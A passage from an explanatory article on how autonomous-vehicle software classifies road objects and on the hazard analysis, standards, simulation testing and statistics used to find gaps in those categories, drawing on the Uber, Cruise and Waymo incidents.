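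Tesla has made the strongest claim for occupancy. Elluswamy (2023), in *CVPR'23 WAD Keynote*, called its occupancy network "robust to ontology errors" and said it required no labeling or design of categories. But in the same talk, Elluswamy described separate predictions for lanes, traffic controls and moving objects such as vehicles and pedestrians. Elluswamy also explained that braking for crossing vehicles, an ability missing in the two Florida crashes, takes more than a position and a speed, because the software must also predict whether the other vehicle will stop. That prediction depends on stop lines, traffic lights and the lanes the vehicle could turn into.

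Huawei's General Obstacle Detection network combines cameras, radar and lidar to recognise things it has never encountered, such as overturned vehicles, crates and fallen rocks, according to *New Huawei technology keeps drivers safe*, a Fierce Network article that Huawei sponsored.

Waabi, which develops self-driving trucks, gives a different reason for using occupancy. It argues that systems which forecast object by object must limit detections to save computing time, and so miss some objects. In Waabi's design, the planner queries the network only about the places and times that matter for a possible path. A later Waabi model, DIO, learns partly from unlabeled lidar data but still uses labeled boxes to separate individual objects.

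Waymo keeps an explicit list of objects and adds other information to it. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one component that turns camera, lidar and radar data into objects, their meanings, and embeddings, which are lists of numbers whose content the network learns for itself. A second component, a vision-language model, interprets unusual scenes. A third uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and propose paths for the car. A separate layer checks each path.

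The embeddings could preserve some of the information otherwise lost at the hand-off to the planner. In early systems, a programmer decided which facts to store about a vehicle, such as its type, its speed and whether its turn signal was on. In a learned format, training determines what to store, as Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* explains. Information about a van's hazard lights could then reach the planner without a dedicated field, but only if keeping it helped the network perform better on its training examples.

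### The cost of braking for everything

Cruise's car braked for occupied space after it had lost its classification of the pedestrian it was about to hit, which is a good argument for systems that respond to occupied space. However, these systems can also mistake sensor noise, steam and plastic bags for obstacles.

As a simplified example of the trade-off, suppose the software checks the lane ahead ten times a second, or 36,000 times an hour, and scores how strongly the sensors indicate an obstacle. When the lane is empty, the scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. When it contains an obstacle, the mean is 6 and the standard deviation is still 1. The car brakes if the score exceeds a threshold.

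| Threshold | False alarms per hour | Obstacles missed in a single check |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 49 | 0.1% |
| 4 | 1.1 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 0.01 | 16% |

At a threshold of 4, for example, each check of an empty lane has a 0.0032% chance of triggering the brakes. At 36,000 checks per hour, that produces 1.1 false alarms per hour. If the car meets a real obstacle of this kind once every 100 hours, it will brake for an empty lane about 114 times for each real obstacle.

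The best threshold depends on how much worse a missed obstacle is than needless braking. If it is 1,000 times worse, the threshold of 4 does the least total harm of the three. Over 100 hours, its total is 114 for false alarms plus 23 for the risk of a miss, or 137, compared with about 160 for a threshold of 5. If a miss is only twice as bad, 5 is the best of the three, although it misses one obstacle in six.

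That second ratio resembles a real scoring rule. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) had people rate possible driving paths from 0 to 10 for Waymo's dataset of rare situations. Raters deducted two points for a safety problem and one for unnecessary braking, and could deduct more when a path had several faults. This rule may work for comparing paths within one scene, but using it to set a braking threshold would be dangerous.

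Software can reduce false alarms by waiting for confirmation. If the car in the example brakes only after three checks in a row exceed a threshold of 3, and the errors are independent, false alarms fall from 49 an hour to about one in 11,000 hours. The two extra checks take 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 44.6 mph travels 4 metres. This is a much better trade-off than Uber's, which suppressed braking for a full second.

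But confirmation filters out only errors that come and go. Steam rising from a manhole persists from one check to the next. It also occupies space, so even a perfect occupancy detector would report it. Elluswamy acknowledged this problem in the 2023 talk, using the examples of smoke and flying paper. Smoke blocks light and fills space, but a car can drive through it.

Designers who want the car to keep going therefore need the software to distinguish harmless filled space from dangerous filled space. "Harmless" and "dangerous" are also categories, although much broader ones than "pedestrian" or "truck", and the software can still assign an object to the wrong one, as when Waymo's software gave a wooden utility pole a low "damage score". Slowing slightly for a doubtful obstacle, such as a bag, would help because it is less likely to cause a rear-end collision than braking hard and leaves more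 time to identify the object.

### Learning to drive from recordings

An end-to-end system can learn from examples which obstacles people brake for, without anyone writing rules for particular objects, such as bags. In the simplest version, developers train a network on recordings of human driving until its paths resemble the ones people took.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GGDriver*, present a good example. Their network receives images from four cameras, the car's speed and acceleration, and an instruction such as "turn left". It proposes 64 paths. For each one, it works out which parts of the images the car would drive through, examines those parts in detail and revises the path. It then examines the final paths in the same way and picks the one with the highest predicted score. During training, the main error for each scene is

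min*ₘ* |*T*ₘ − *T*\*|,

where *T*ₘ is one of the proposed paths and *T*\* is the path the human took. Only the closest proposal counts, so the others can represent different manoeuvres.

The network receives no boxes, maps or object labels during training. It scored 8.11 on the WOD-E2E test, where scores run from 4 to 10, ahead of the nine other methods Sun and colleagues compared. *S4-Driver* (2025) reports that earlier systems without human labels often did worse than those with them, so this result is progress. *DriveZero* (2026) also used no labels for detection or segmentation. It scored 94.8 out of 100 on NAVSIM, a widely used planning benchmark, the same as the human drivers.

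There are good reasons to want to drop the labels. *EponaV2* (2026) argues that they are expensive, which makes it hard to train on very large amounts of driving. Sun and colleagues add that labels shape a model "around what an annotator chose to label". An end-to-end system also doesn't have to reduce an object to its most likely class before planning, so the fault that erased Herzberg's tracking history could not occur in the same form.

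Tesla now uses this approach in its cars. In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Elluswamy (2025) said that the link between separate perception and planning modules can lose critical information. In one of his videos, a Tesla waits for the last of several chickens to cross the road. In another, it backs up and drives around geese that stay put. In a third, a car ahead spins toward a barrier, and the Tesla brakes at roughly 4 m/s² before that car hits the barrier and bounces back into the Tesla's lane. Cruise's software had no way to represent such an indirect danger when the Nissan hit the pedestrian. Tesla chose these videos, so they show what the system can do but not how often it does it.

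### Where the categories return

Developers of end-to-end systems still have to choose training examples, and often use categories to do so. Tesla's cars record far more driving than the company can store. Elluswamy said the company selects clips using explicit triggers, small networks that detect particular scenarios, and comparisons between what the model predicted and what happened. The first two methods find only what somebody decided to look for, while the comparisons need no list of scenarios and could catch something nobody had thought of.

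Xu and colleagues describe in unusual detail how they selected data for Waymo's dataset. They sorted driving logs into 11 groups, including construction, cyclists, special vehicles and "foreign object debris". They searched the logs with a language model and with rules based on automatic labels from object detection, tracking and prediction. In one set of 6.4 million miles, the search selected 6,888 miles, and people then rejected about 70% of that material. An object that the automatic labels missed would have been less likely to enter the dataset, although the language model or manual selection could still have added it.

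The published search criteria include uniformed people directing traffic and emergency vehicles blocking the road. They don't mention school buses, though the manually selected scenes may contain some. Others have since added categories to the same recordings, as *HERMES* (2026) did with its annotations of rare scenarios.

Even when a rare situation is in the data, it may have little influence on training. Suppose one example in 10,000 shows an officer directing traffic, and the network's path is off by 5 metres in each of these examples. They add only half a millimetre to the average error. Developers can give such examples more weight, but they have to identify them first. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) recommends concentrating human labeling on "high-value" scenarios, which requires someone to decide which scenarios those are.

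Another weakness of imitation is that a network can learn to break the rules that human drivers break. When a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus in Austin in January 2026, five other vehicles did the same, and a network trained on those drivers would have learned to pass.

Object labels can also return as auxiliary tasks, extra outputs that help a network learn or help engineers understand it. Elluswamy said that Tesla's network can still produce occupancy, objects, traffic lights and road boundaries, although only its control commands drive the car. The planner in *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) learns partly from its own perception outputs, which classify moving objects as pedestrians, cyclists or vehicles and have no obvious place for a loose horse. Auxiliary labels are less restrictive than a class list passed from perception to planning, because the network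 can also pass on information that the labels don't cover.

DriveZero avoids such labels by learning from the internal features of general-purpose vision models, as does *World4Drive* (2025). These models cover far more than any driving dataset, but what they can distinguish still depends on the images and training methods their developers chose.

Evaluation is the third place where designers' choices matter. NAVSIM's basic score combines collisions, staying on the drivable area, time to collision, comfort and progress. A car that drove past a stopped school bus without coming close to anyone could score well on all five. Sun and colleagues trained their network's scoring component on values computed by NAVSIM's code, so for that benchmark the choice of measures also affected training. The collision measures need annotated positions for other road users, and Xu and colleagues point out that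 this makes them impractical for something like a flock of birds.

Their alternative is to compare a planned path with three paths that people have rated. A plan close enough to a rated path gets that path's rating *s*. Further away, the score falls to

*s* × 0.1^(*r* − 1),

where *r* is the distance from the rated path divided by the allowed distance. At 11 metres per second or more, the allowed sideways distance after three seconds is 1 metre. A plan 1.5 metres to the side of a path rated 10 would therefore get 10 × 0.1^0.5, or 3.2, at that moment. The final score averages the results at three and five seconds and can't fall below 4.

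This can penalise driving past a school bus even without a label for buses, as long as the raters know the rule and the dataset includes the scene. It still relies on some human judgment about what matters, but that judgment applies to the whole manoeuvre, which is closer to what safety requires than a list of object categories.

These scores are also weak evidence of reliability. GGDriver successfully completed 45% of the 220 short simulated routes in Bench2Drive, where the software controls the car throughout, and it was weakest at giving way.

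### When free space is not permission to drive

To avoid many of the hazards in the crash and recall reports, a car only needs to detect that space is occupied. A car that treated every solid upright object as an obstacle would have avoided the utility pole in Phoenix. A car can also avoid a stationary person without classifying them, whether they are standing, using a wheelchair or lying in the road, if its sensors detect them in time.

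A stopped school bus is a different problem because a car has to wait even if the space beside the bus is free. A more accurate occupancy grid would only increase the software's confidence that the way was clear. Waymo's 2025 account describes a similar case, in which a vehicle is burning beside a clear lane. Waymo's vision-language model can interpret the scene and prompt the car to turn around or take another route.

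Waymo argues that this is why a car needs more than one network. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), its vice president Srikanth Thirumalai says that "pure end-to-end systems" can't meet the company's safety standard at its scale. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are taking the end-to-end approach. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), its validation layer checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. To check a path against school bus laws, however, such a layer needs input identifying the school bus and showing that its signals are on, so it needs those categories too.

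Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument, and its record doesn't show whether the argument is right. The same 2026 article gives a police officer's hand signals as an example of what Waymo's vision-language model helps interpret. About three months later, Waymo filed the recall over a car that had followed an officer's directions until something blocked the car's view.

To handle that case, a system needs memory as well as understanding. GGDriver works from current camera images and the car's own motion, so once a truck hides the officer, nothing in its input records the instruction. It therefore has an ontology gap even though it has no class list. A network that receives a longer stretch of video could in principle learn to keep waiting, and Elluswamy discussed inputs of about 30 seconds. But it would also have to learn when an instruction ends, such as when the officer waves the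 car on or leaves. WOD-E2E scores only the next five seconds of driving, so a car could pass by stopping correctly and still drive off later while the officer is out of sight.

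## Checking categories and hand-offs by analysis and simulation

Modular software has an advantage over an end-to-end network because engineers have written down many of its rules and can check them before a car moves. The forecasting rules in Uber's Tempe software are short enough to check by hand. According to the NTSB, the forecast for an object depended on its label, whether that label had just changed and, for pedestrians, whether a crosswalk was nearby. With four possible labels, there are 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 cases to check.

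### The Tempe rules in 16 cells

The table gives the forecast for a person walking across a traffic lane, under each label that the software might rightly or wrongly assign.

| Label | Place | Label steady | Label just changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | near a crosswalk | along the lane | open: along the lane or stationary |
| Vehicle | away from one | along the lane | open: along the lane or stationary |
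| Pedestrian | near a crosswalk | open: probably across the road | open: probably across the road |
| Pedestrian | away from one | across the road, at the measured velocity | open: probably stationary |
| Bicyclist | near a crosswalk | along the lane | open: along the lane or stationary |
| Bicyclist | away from one | along the lane | open: along the lane or stationary |
| Other | near a crosswalk | stationary | stationary |
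| Other | away from one | stationary | stationary |

The NTSB's account leaves seven cells in the table open. For a newly labeled bicyclist, the written rule gives a path along the lane, but the log lists one as stationary at 2.6 seconds before impact and one as moving in the car's own lane at 1.2 seconds. The log also lists a newly labeled vehicle as stationary. Pedestrians near a crosswalk had an explicit goal, but the NTSB does not state what it was. A newly labeled pedestrian away from a crosswalk had neither a goal nor a usable history, so the software had little to base a forecast on. The rules mention crosswalks only for pedestrians, and the table assumes that the other labels worked the same way everywhere.

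Eight of the cells apply to someone crossing mid-block. The software forecasts that the person will cross in only one of them, the cell for a steadily labeled pedestrian. Settling the open cells either way would not add another cell with that forecast. Herzberg's case never fell in that cell because the software never labeled her a pedestrian.

The table also helps in judging ATG's repairs. After the crash, ATG changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changed, which in effect makes the last column match the one before it. ATG also made crossing mid-block a possible goal for pedestrians. But the software could still predict that a person it consistently mislabels as a bicyclist will move along the lane, unless the engineers also gave past movement more weight relative to the goal. The NTSB does not report whether they did.

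A table like this can only show problems that involve the factors in its columns. An engineer who considered labels and crosswalks, but not changes of label, would have drawn eight cells. The cell for a pedestrian crossing mid-block would have looked fine, and the table would not have shown the lost tracking history.

### Methods of hazard analysis

Hazard analysis, the systematic search for ways a system could cause harm, gives engineers some help in choosing the columns. *Systematizing the Unusual* (Czarnecki, 2026) compares its main methods.

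A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, starts from the design. The analyst applies guidewords such as "less", "more", "late", "early" and "none" to each element. One element of Uber's design was the tracking history that the prediction module used. For "none", the analyst asks when that history could be absent and what the software would then predict, which leads to the last column of the table. For "late", applied to the label, the analyst asks how the software treats an object before settling on a class. The analyst needs the class list and the contents of each message, but does not have to foresee the specific case of a woman pushing a bicycle.

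In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, the analyst lists the actions a controller can take, such as braking, and asks when it would be dangerous to take each one, omit it, mistime it or stop it too soon. The analyst then looks for causes, including false information about the thing being controlled. In Tempe, the dangerous omission was not braking for a person who was crossing, and one cause was a forecast that she would stay where she was. An analyst applying STPA to a class list asks what the planner needs to know about an object to act safely, and whether the label provides that information. For a car waiting beside a school bus, the dangerous action is moving off, and the planner needs to know whether the bus's signals are on. An analyst who had identified that danger would have had reason to look for any other rule that could make the car move,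 such as Waymo's rule about priority vehicles.

Two other common methods, failure mode and effects analysis and fault tree analysis, focus on parts that break. They fit the Tempe case poorly because ATG's software followed its rules and reported no failure.

*Objects, Properties, Relations, Assertions* describes ontological hazard analysis, the method of Peter Ladkin, who criticised Uber's categories in 2019. The analyst first describes a system's objects, their properties and the relations between them very abstractly, looks for hazards, and sets safety requirements. The analyst then repeats the process in more detail, checking each time that the design still meets the earlier requirements. One example concerns messages between a car's sensors and its brakes and steering. Before any hardware is chosen, the analyst finds that a message can get lost, arrive with different contents, or arrive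 although nobody sent it. Similarly, an object's label can be missing, be false, or belong to something that isn't there.

The same text gives an example of how this can fail. A pressure tank might burst at a weak riveted joint, but the analyst's starting diagram shows no joints, so the first analysis cannot include them.

### What the standards ask of a class list

The older car-safety standard, ISO 26262, deals mainly with malfunctions. ISO 21448, whose first full edition replaced a preliminary one in 2022, covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). It addresses the hazards of a system that works as designed but whose design or performance is inadequate for the situation. Uber's forecasting rules fit that description.

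ISO 21448 requires developers to look for triggering conditions, circumstances that expose such a weakness, and distinguishes known dangerous scenarios from undiscovered ones. Czarnecki points out that the standard gives some examples of these conditions but no systematic method for finding others. Birkemeyer, Fuchs and colleagues similarly object that it requires scenario-based testing without suggesting a practical way to do it effectively. Rabe (2026) adds that it lacks explicit support for managing datasets. That omission matters here because a detector can learn to ignore a wheelchair user through its dataset's labeling rules, before any scenario test begins.

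UL 4600, a US standard for products that operate without human supervision, comes closer to addressing the class list directly. It requires a safety case, which UL Standards & Engagement describes in *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. For perception, the developer must define the system's categories and argue that they cover the operational design domain (ODD) acceptably. The third edition, from March 2023, added self-driving trucks and is the most recent one listed by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI).

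The standard also has long lists of "prompt elements", topics that a developer has to consider. These lists are not exhaustive, and design teams are expected to add items for their own ODD, according to the scope statement reproduced by GlobalSpec. But UL 4600 "is not a test", as Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* put it in 2020. It does not prescribe a class list. Someone still has to judge the developer's argument, and Uber would have had difficulty explaining why its software could safely assume that unidentified objects stay still.

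ISO 34503, published in 2023, provides a hierarchical vocabulary for describing an operational design domain (ODD), divided into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements such as traffic. It covers where a car may drive and what it may meet there but not what its software can represent, so it is useful to compare the two. For example, if the ODD includes rural roads where people ride horses, an engineer can check which label a horse and rider would receive and what movement that label implies.

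*Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* (Ryan and McDermid, 2024) notes that descriptions of the operating domain rest on human understanding of what varies, and that developers use them to shape data collection, testing and deployment. Anything a description omits can therefore be missing from all three. Changing the vocabulary later is also risky. When ASAM reclassified wheelchairs as vehicles, for example, it changed which objects the term "vehicle" covers. *Design considerations for ODD ontology* (Connected Places Catapult, 2021) recommends tying every description to one version of the language and showing users any change of meaning when they move to another.

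ISO's *Road vehicles* (2023), also known as ISO 23150, standardizes one of the hand-offs by specifying the messages between a car's sensors and the unit that combines their data. It groups potentially moving objects, road objects and static objects separately, so an engineer can check on paper where a traffic cone belongs and what happens if the wind moves it. The standard does not cover the later hand-off between classification and prediction, where Uber's fault lay.

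### Lists and ontologies of the road

Checking a class list also requires something to compare it with. In *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?*, Koopman and Fratrik (2019) published the lists they had built up while working on autonomous vehicles, arranged along four axes: operating conditions, objects and events, the car's own manoeuvres, and fault handling.

Besides roads and weather, the operating conditions include local customs for signalling to other drivers, the age of the map data, and which rare things, such as toll booths, the designers count as in scope. The objects include street dining, funeral processions, draft animals, cargo spills and low-flying aircraft. The events include civilians directing traffic, objects that stay still when a driver would expect them to move, and common human rule-breaking, such as "crossing mid-block when far from an intersection".

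Koopman and Fratrik argue that developers have to deal with every combination across the four axes, either by making the car handle it or by excluding it from the car's intended use. They warn against dismissing a combination as unlikely, because a large fleet will often encounter unlikely situations. The Tempe crash combined a mid-block crossing, which is on the list of events, with a transient classification error, which is on the list of faults. A team that worked through each list separately could have addressed both items and still missed the danger of their occurring together.

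Czarnecki has tried to generate a list more systematically by combining guidewords such as "unsecured", "malfunctioning" and "exploding" with elements of a road ontology such as cargo, traffic lights and manholes. The analyst discards combinations that make no sense, but some that sound absurd do occur. New York City's fire department responded to nearly 4,000 calls about manhole explosions between 2009 and 2018.

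The resulting catalogue has 347 hazardous conditions. About 100 of them, or roughly 29%, came from the first pass on paper, in which GPT-4 and GPT-5 helped suggest candidates. Czarnecki found the rest while searching for and analysing recordings, mostly from North America. The collection now holds 893 videos and 344 images. The 29% is a rare measure of how much careful analysis can find without observing the road, though a longer first pass might have found more, and nobody knows how many conditions are still missing.

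Several entries match failures in the crash and recall reports, including a pedestrian trapped under a vehicle and dragged, unclear signals from a person directing traffic, and failure to stop for a school bus. These matches are weak evidence of foresight, because Czarnecki knew about the Cruise crash and cites it. The catalogue has pedestrians on stilts and pogo sticks but no specific entry for someone walking steadily across the road mid-block. The nearest entries are "pedestrian in unusual location on road" and "pedestrian darting into vehicle path". A search for unusual hazards can miss an ordinary event for which the software has a bad rule.

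An ontology can also contain rules from which a computer generates scenes. Bagschik, Menzel and Maurer (2017) took this approach in *Ontology based Scene Creation for the Development of Automated Vehicles*, after combining entries in an ordinary database had produced many physically impossible scenes. They divide a scene into five layers: the road, its signs and barriers, temporary changes such as roadworks, objects, and the weather and light. Rules limit how the elements can combine. For example, a car can change to the lane on its left only if that lane exists and has no car in the way.

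One ontology for German motorways had 284 classes and 75 rules. For a three-lane road with three vehicles, it produced 1,016 scenes. It would have produced more than three times as many without a rule that counts scenes as the same if they differ only by two cars swapping places. Analysts can check the ontology instead of reading every scene.

Any gap in the ontology carries over to every scene, though. Each lane position held one vehicle regardless of its size, so the program could not produce two motorcycles riding beside a truck. The first trial also left out the layer for temporary changes, which would include the closed lanes that Waymo's cars drove into. *Enhancing Scenario-based Testing for Automated Driving Systems* identifies the more general weakness that these ontologies describe separate scenes and do not capture well how objects change from one to the next. Uber's software failed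 because of how a label changed over time, and a description of the road does not include that change because it happened inside the computer.

### From 170 billion combinations to a few hundred

The number of combinations quickly becomes unmanageable. *A Dependency-based Combinatorial Approach for Reducing Effort for Scenario-based Safety Analysis* (Madala, Do and Avalos-Gonzalez, 2021) uses an example table from the preliminary edition of ISO 21448, which lists 12 factors, such as climate, road shape and lighting, with between 4 and 16 values each. These give 169,554,739,200 combinations, not counting different car speeds or amounts of rain.

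They reduced the number of combinations to test with t-way testing, a technique from software engineering. The test set only has to include every combination of values for any *t* of the factors, rather than every full combination. For example, four kinds of weather, three road surfaces and three times of day make 36 full combinations, but 12 well-chosen ones include every pair of values at least once.

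| Coverage of the ISO table | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Every pair of values | 266 |
| Every set of three | 4,032 |
| Every set of four | 55,075 |
| Everything | 169,554,739,200 |

The set for pairs could hardly be smaller, because two of the factors have 16 values each and so form 256 pairs between them.

Testing small combinations of factors works if failures need only a few factors to coincide. In ordinary software, according to Madala and colleagues, testing all pairs of settings exposes about 62% to 97% of faults, and testing all sets of four exposes 96% to 100%. They had no such figures for autonomous vehicles. In their own simulation of a car cutting in, 80 tests covering all pairs revealed the same two causes of collision as the full set of 640, and took 104 minutes instead of 225. But this was an easy case, because both causes were starting positions that left too little distance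 between the cars, which led to collisions regardless of the other settings.

The Tempe crash required at least three conditions at once: a person crossing, no crosswalk and an unstable label. The ISO table has a value for "pedestrian walking across", and even the 266 combinations left after pruning would almost certainly include one where this happens without a crosswalk. But the table has no factor for a changing label, so none of the 170 billion combinations includes one. Pruning affects only how efficiently engineers test the factors already in the table.

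Other researchers have automated more of this process. *Ontology-based test generation for automated and autonomous driving* (2020) converts an ontology directly into combinatorial tests for a simulator. The main alternative is search-based testing, which uses the results of earlier tests to choose later ones. *An empirical comparison of combinatorial testing and search-based testing* found that combinatorial tests covered the most combinations, but that both approaches exposed faults and seemed to complement each other.

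### Changing labels in simulation

Engineers can also test a hand-off directly by replaying a scene in a simulator and altering only the label that reaches the prediction module, while keeping the object's position and movement the same. They can change the label to another class, delay it or remove it.

The car may behave differently with each label, since it may reasonably leave more room for a pedestrian than for a parked trailer. To pass the test, its plan must remain safe, for instance by letting the car stop before it reaches the person's true path. The engineers know that path because they wrote the scene, so they don't have to decide what the correct forecast would have been for each label.

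The Tempe log suggests which label changes are worth testing. After a new label, the software took 0.1 to 0.3 seconds to forecast that the object would move, while the car travelled 2 to 6 metres. A brief flip from "pedestrian" to another label would therefore have delayed the software only slightly, and it had well over a second to start braking. It might well have passed a test with one flip and a quick return to the right label. The danger came from repeated flips and from a wrong label that stayed in place, so a useful set of tests needs to include both.

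At ten updates a second, a three-second approach has 30 updates, and with four possible labels at each there are 4³⁰, or about 10¹⁸, possible label sequences. Engineers can start with the 348 sequences in which the label changes once (29 moments × 4 labels before the change × 3 after it). The label changes twice in another 14,616. They can also use sequences from real recordings, such as the thousands of switches between named classes that Ivanovic and colleagues found in Lyft's data.

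Random sampling is a poor way to look for rare failures. In 2019, Saurabh Jha and colleagues presented DriveFI, a tool that injects faults into running driving software, and tested it on systems from NVIDIA and Baidu. When a learned model chose which faults to inject and when, DriveFI found 561 safety-critical faults in less than four hours, while several weeks of random injection found none. These were computing faults in general, not label changes, so the results don't show how often a flipped label is dangerous. They do suggest that finding no failures after flipping labels at random would be very weak evidence of safety.

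A car that brakes for everything would pass all these tests, so the set also needs harmless scenes, such as a person walking along the pavement while the system's label for them keeps changing, and a limit on how often the car may brake without cause. ATG introduced its one-second delay because of false alarms, and tests that ignored false alarms would push designers toward systems that produce them.

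A test that alters only labels is also easier than many real events. Cruise's software lost its classification of the pedestrian and its accurate track of her at around the same time. A simulation that removed her label but kept her position perfect would have tested only the loss of classification. An end-to-end network may have no label to alter. Engineers can change the images instead, but it is then harder to tell which part of the network's internal information caused a bad plan.

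### Whether anyone would have drawn the table in time

Ladkin found it hard to believe that a company could have overlooked pedestrians away from crossings, because pedestrians and cyclists are well known to be vulnerable and their casualties had been rising in most countries. He relied on press accounts that described a missing class, but his argument applies equally to a missing goal.

One objection to this analysis is that it relies on hindsight. Visual Expert, the human factors website, raises this objection to judgments of the Tempe operator, and it applies to judgments of the engineers too. The table above has only 16 cells because we now know which questions mattered. Before the crash, an engineer could have asked about darkness, clothing, walking speed, groups of people and much else. Ten yes-or-no questions about four classes would have produced 4,096 cells, and the important ones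 would have been much harder to spot.

This objection is a weak defence of the jaywalking rule. ATG trained its operators with jaywalking dummies, so it had already identified the event and was relying on a human to deal with it. The objection is stronger for the lost tracking history, which was an internal detail of the software and may have seemed sensible to whoever designed it. Even so, asking what happens when an input is missing is a routine step in a HAZOP, and the method was available, since Britain's Ministry of Defence had published a HAZOP standard for programmable electronics by 2000. It is impossible to know whether a team using it would have noticed this particular cell and thought it urgent.

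In a fair test, analysts would work from the specification of a system whose later failures are on record but unknown to them, and would be scored on how many of those failures they predict and how many false leads they produce. Czarnecki's 100 conditions out of 347 don't come from such a test, because the same person did the desk work and then searched the recordings. Koopman and Fratrik's lists don't provide one either, since they came out ten months after Herzberg's death.

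Some engineers who replied to Ladkin questioned whether cars need detailed classes. Kevin Driscoll of Honeywell suggested that two might be enough, one for objects that would be dangerous to hit and one for things like snow and plastic bags that a car can safely drive through. Peter Bishop, chief scientist at the safety consultancy Adelard, went further and proposed a system without machine learning that would find objects using infrared and radar, extrapolate their current speed and react to any possible collision.

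Under Bishop's rule, every cell in the table would contain the same forecast, that the object would keep crossing the road at its measured speed, and the Uber car would have had time to stop. But another participant had argued the day before that predicting what an object will do next requires classifying it. A pedestrian waiting to cross has a speed of zero, so extrapolation predicts that they will stay at the curb. A car can make one forecast from an object's speed and another from its class, and prepare for both. This protects against a false assumption in either forecast but leads to more braking. The car would still need classes for school buses and police officers, whose signals matter more than their movement.

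### What regulators see before deployment

Legal requirements differ widely between countries. UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that keep their lane automatically on motorways, requires the manufacturer to analyse hazards and document the system for an approval authority. It names STPA among the suitable methods. The manufacturer may keep its most confidential material on its own premises but must let the authority inspect it there. The UN's forum for vehicle rules has also prepared a broader regulation on automated driving, based on a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, tests, and monitoring of cars on the road.

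In Britain, under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle needs government authorisation before anyone can use it as a self-driving vehicle. It must be able to travel safely and legally without a person monitoring it, and the safety principles under the Act must aim for at least the standard of careful and competent human drivers. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027 and to allow passenger pilots under permits before then.

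The United States has no equivalent federal approval. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles' compliance with federal safety standards, which do not cover how software classifies objects. ISHN's *NTSB report on deadly automated vehicle crash slams Uber* reported that the NTSB asked NHTSA after the Tempe crash to require safety self-assessments, but federal policy has kept them voluntary. UL 4600 is also voluntary. Some states, including California, require permits.

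An approval authority applying the UN rules can therefore ask about a car's object categories before the car goes on sale. NHTSA has usually asked afterwards, as when it asked how Waymo's cars classify stopped school buses. None of these rules requires a company to publish its class list, and the public knows Uber's four classes because the NTSB investigated a death.

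## Estimating and finding unseen cases from driving data

Engineers working on paper can check only the factors they thought to list. Driving logs also contain things nobody listed, and a method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 uses such records to estimate how much remains unseen. Good and Alan Turing developed it while breaking German ciphers.

Suppose a company logs 100,000 encounters with things on the road and sorts them into types, 40 of which occur exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next encounter will be of a new type is

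*f*₁ / *n* = 40 / 100,000 = 0.04%,

where *f*₁ is the number of types seen once and *n* is the number of encounters. If the company's cars then have 10 million similar encounters, about 4,000 of them will involve types missing from the log. There may be far fewer than 4,000 new types, since each can turn up repeatedly.

This works because each logged encounter can be treated as if it came after the other 99,999. Its type would then be new only if that type occurred once in the log, which is true of 40 encounters. The next encounter should therefore have about a 40 in 100,000 chance of being a new type. The estimate is rough because so few types occurred once, and chance alone could easily have produced 30 or 50 of them.

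*How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) notes that the method assumes the training data are a random sample. Driving logs are not random samples, because cars repeat the same routes and record the same object many times. If engineers counted every video frame as an encounter, hardly any type would occur only once, and the estimate would fall to nearly zero.

### What a clean record can rule out

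A related calculation applies when a particular failure has never happened. If the failure has probability *p* in each of *N* independent trials, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)^*N*. This equals 5% when *p* is about 3/*N*, so statisticians use 3/*N* as the 95% upper bound on *p*, a shortcut called the rule of three. A car that has handled 3,000 stopped school buses correctly could still fail at one in every 1,000. A fleet with that failure rate would fail about 20 times in its next 20,000 encounters.

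Ruling out rare failures takes a very large number of miles. Cruise's higher estimate of how often its dragging crash would recur was once every 10 million miles, and ruling out that rate would take 30 million miles without a recurrence. All vehicles with California testing permits covered just over 9 million miles combined in the year to November 2025, and they ran many different versions of software (California DMV, 2026).

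*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) adds a hypothetical unseen category of a chosen frequency and calculates how many scenarios a dataset needs before that category would very probably have appeared. If the category makes up one in 10,000 scenarios, the dataset needs about 30,000 scenarios for 95% confidence. If there are 1,000 categories that rare, it needs about 99,000 to include all of them with the same confidence.

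### Why fixing each surprise may not be enough

Koopman argued in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that a company may never reach acceptable safety by driving its cars and fixing each failure, because of a heavy tail, meaning a very large number of rare events that together happen often. The table compares two hypothetical worlds in which surprises are equally common.

| | Few types | Heavy tail |
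|---|---|---|
| Types of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| Frequency of each type | once per million miles | once per billion miles |
| Surprises in 10 million test miles | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Types seen exactly once | almost none | about 990 |
| Surprise rate before any fixes | one per 10,000 miles | one per 10,000 miles |
| Surprise rate after fixing every type seen | almost zero | one per 10,100 miles |

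In the heavy-tailed world, engineers fix nearly 1,000 problems and the car is hardly any safer. The Good–Turing estimate distinguishes the two worlds because it gives a 99% chance that the next surprise in the heavy-tailed world will be new.

In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman accepts that companies only have to catch enough rare cases to make the remaining risk tolerable. He thinks that is "easily a decade away", if it is possible at all. He also warns that retraining may not fix a problem even after a company finds it.

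The table's assumption that each type needs its own fix is too pessimistic. Cruise's rule that unidentified occupied space may be a person, for example, covers thousands of types. Most surprises also hurt nobody. Waymo's low rate of injury crashes is good evidence that a long tail of odd events need not injure many people, although it can't show whether this holds for very rare, very severe events.

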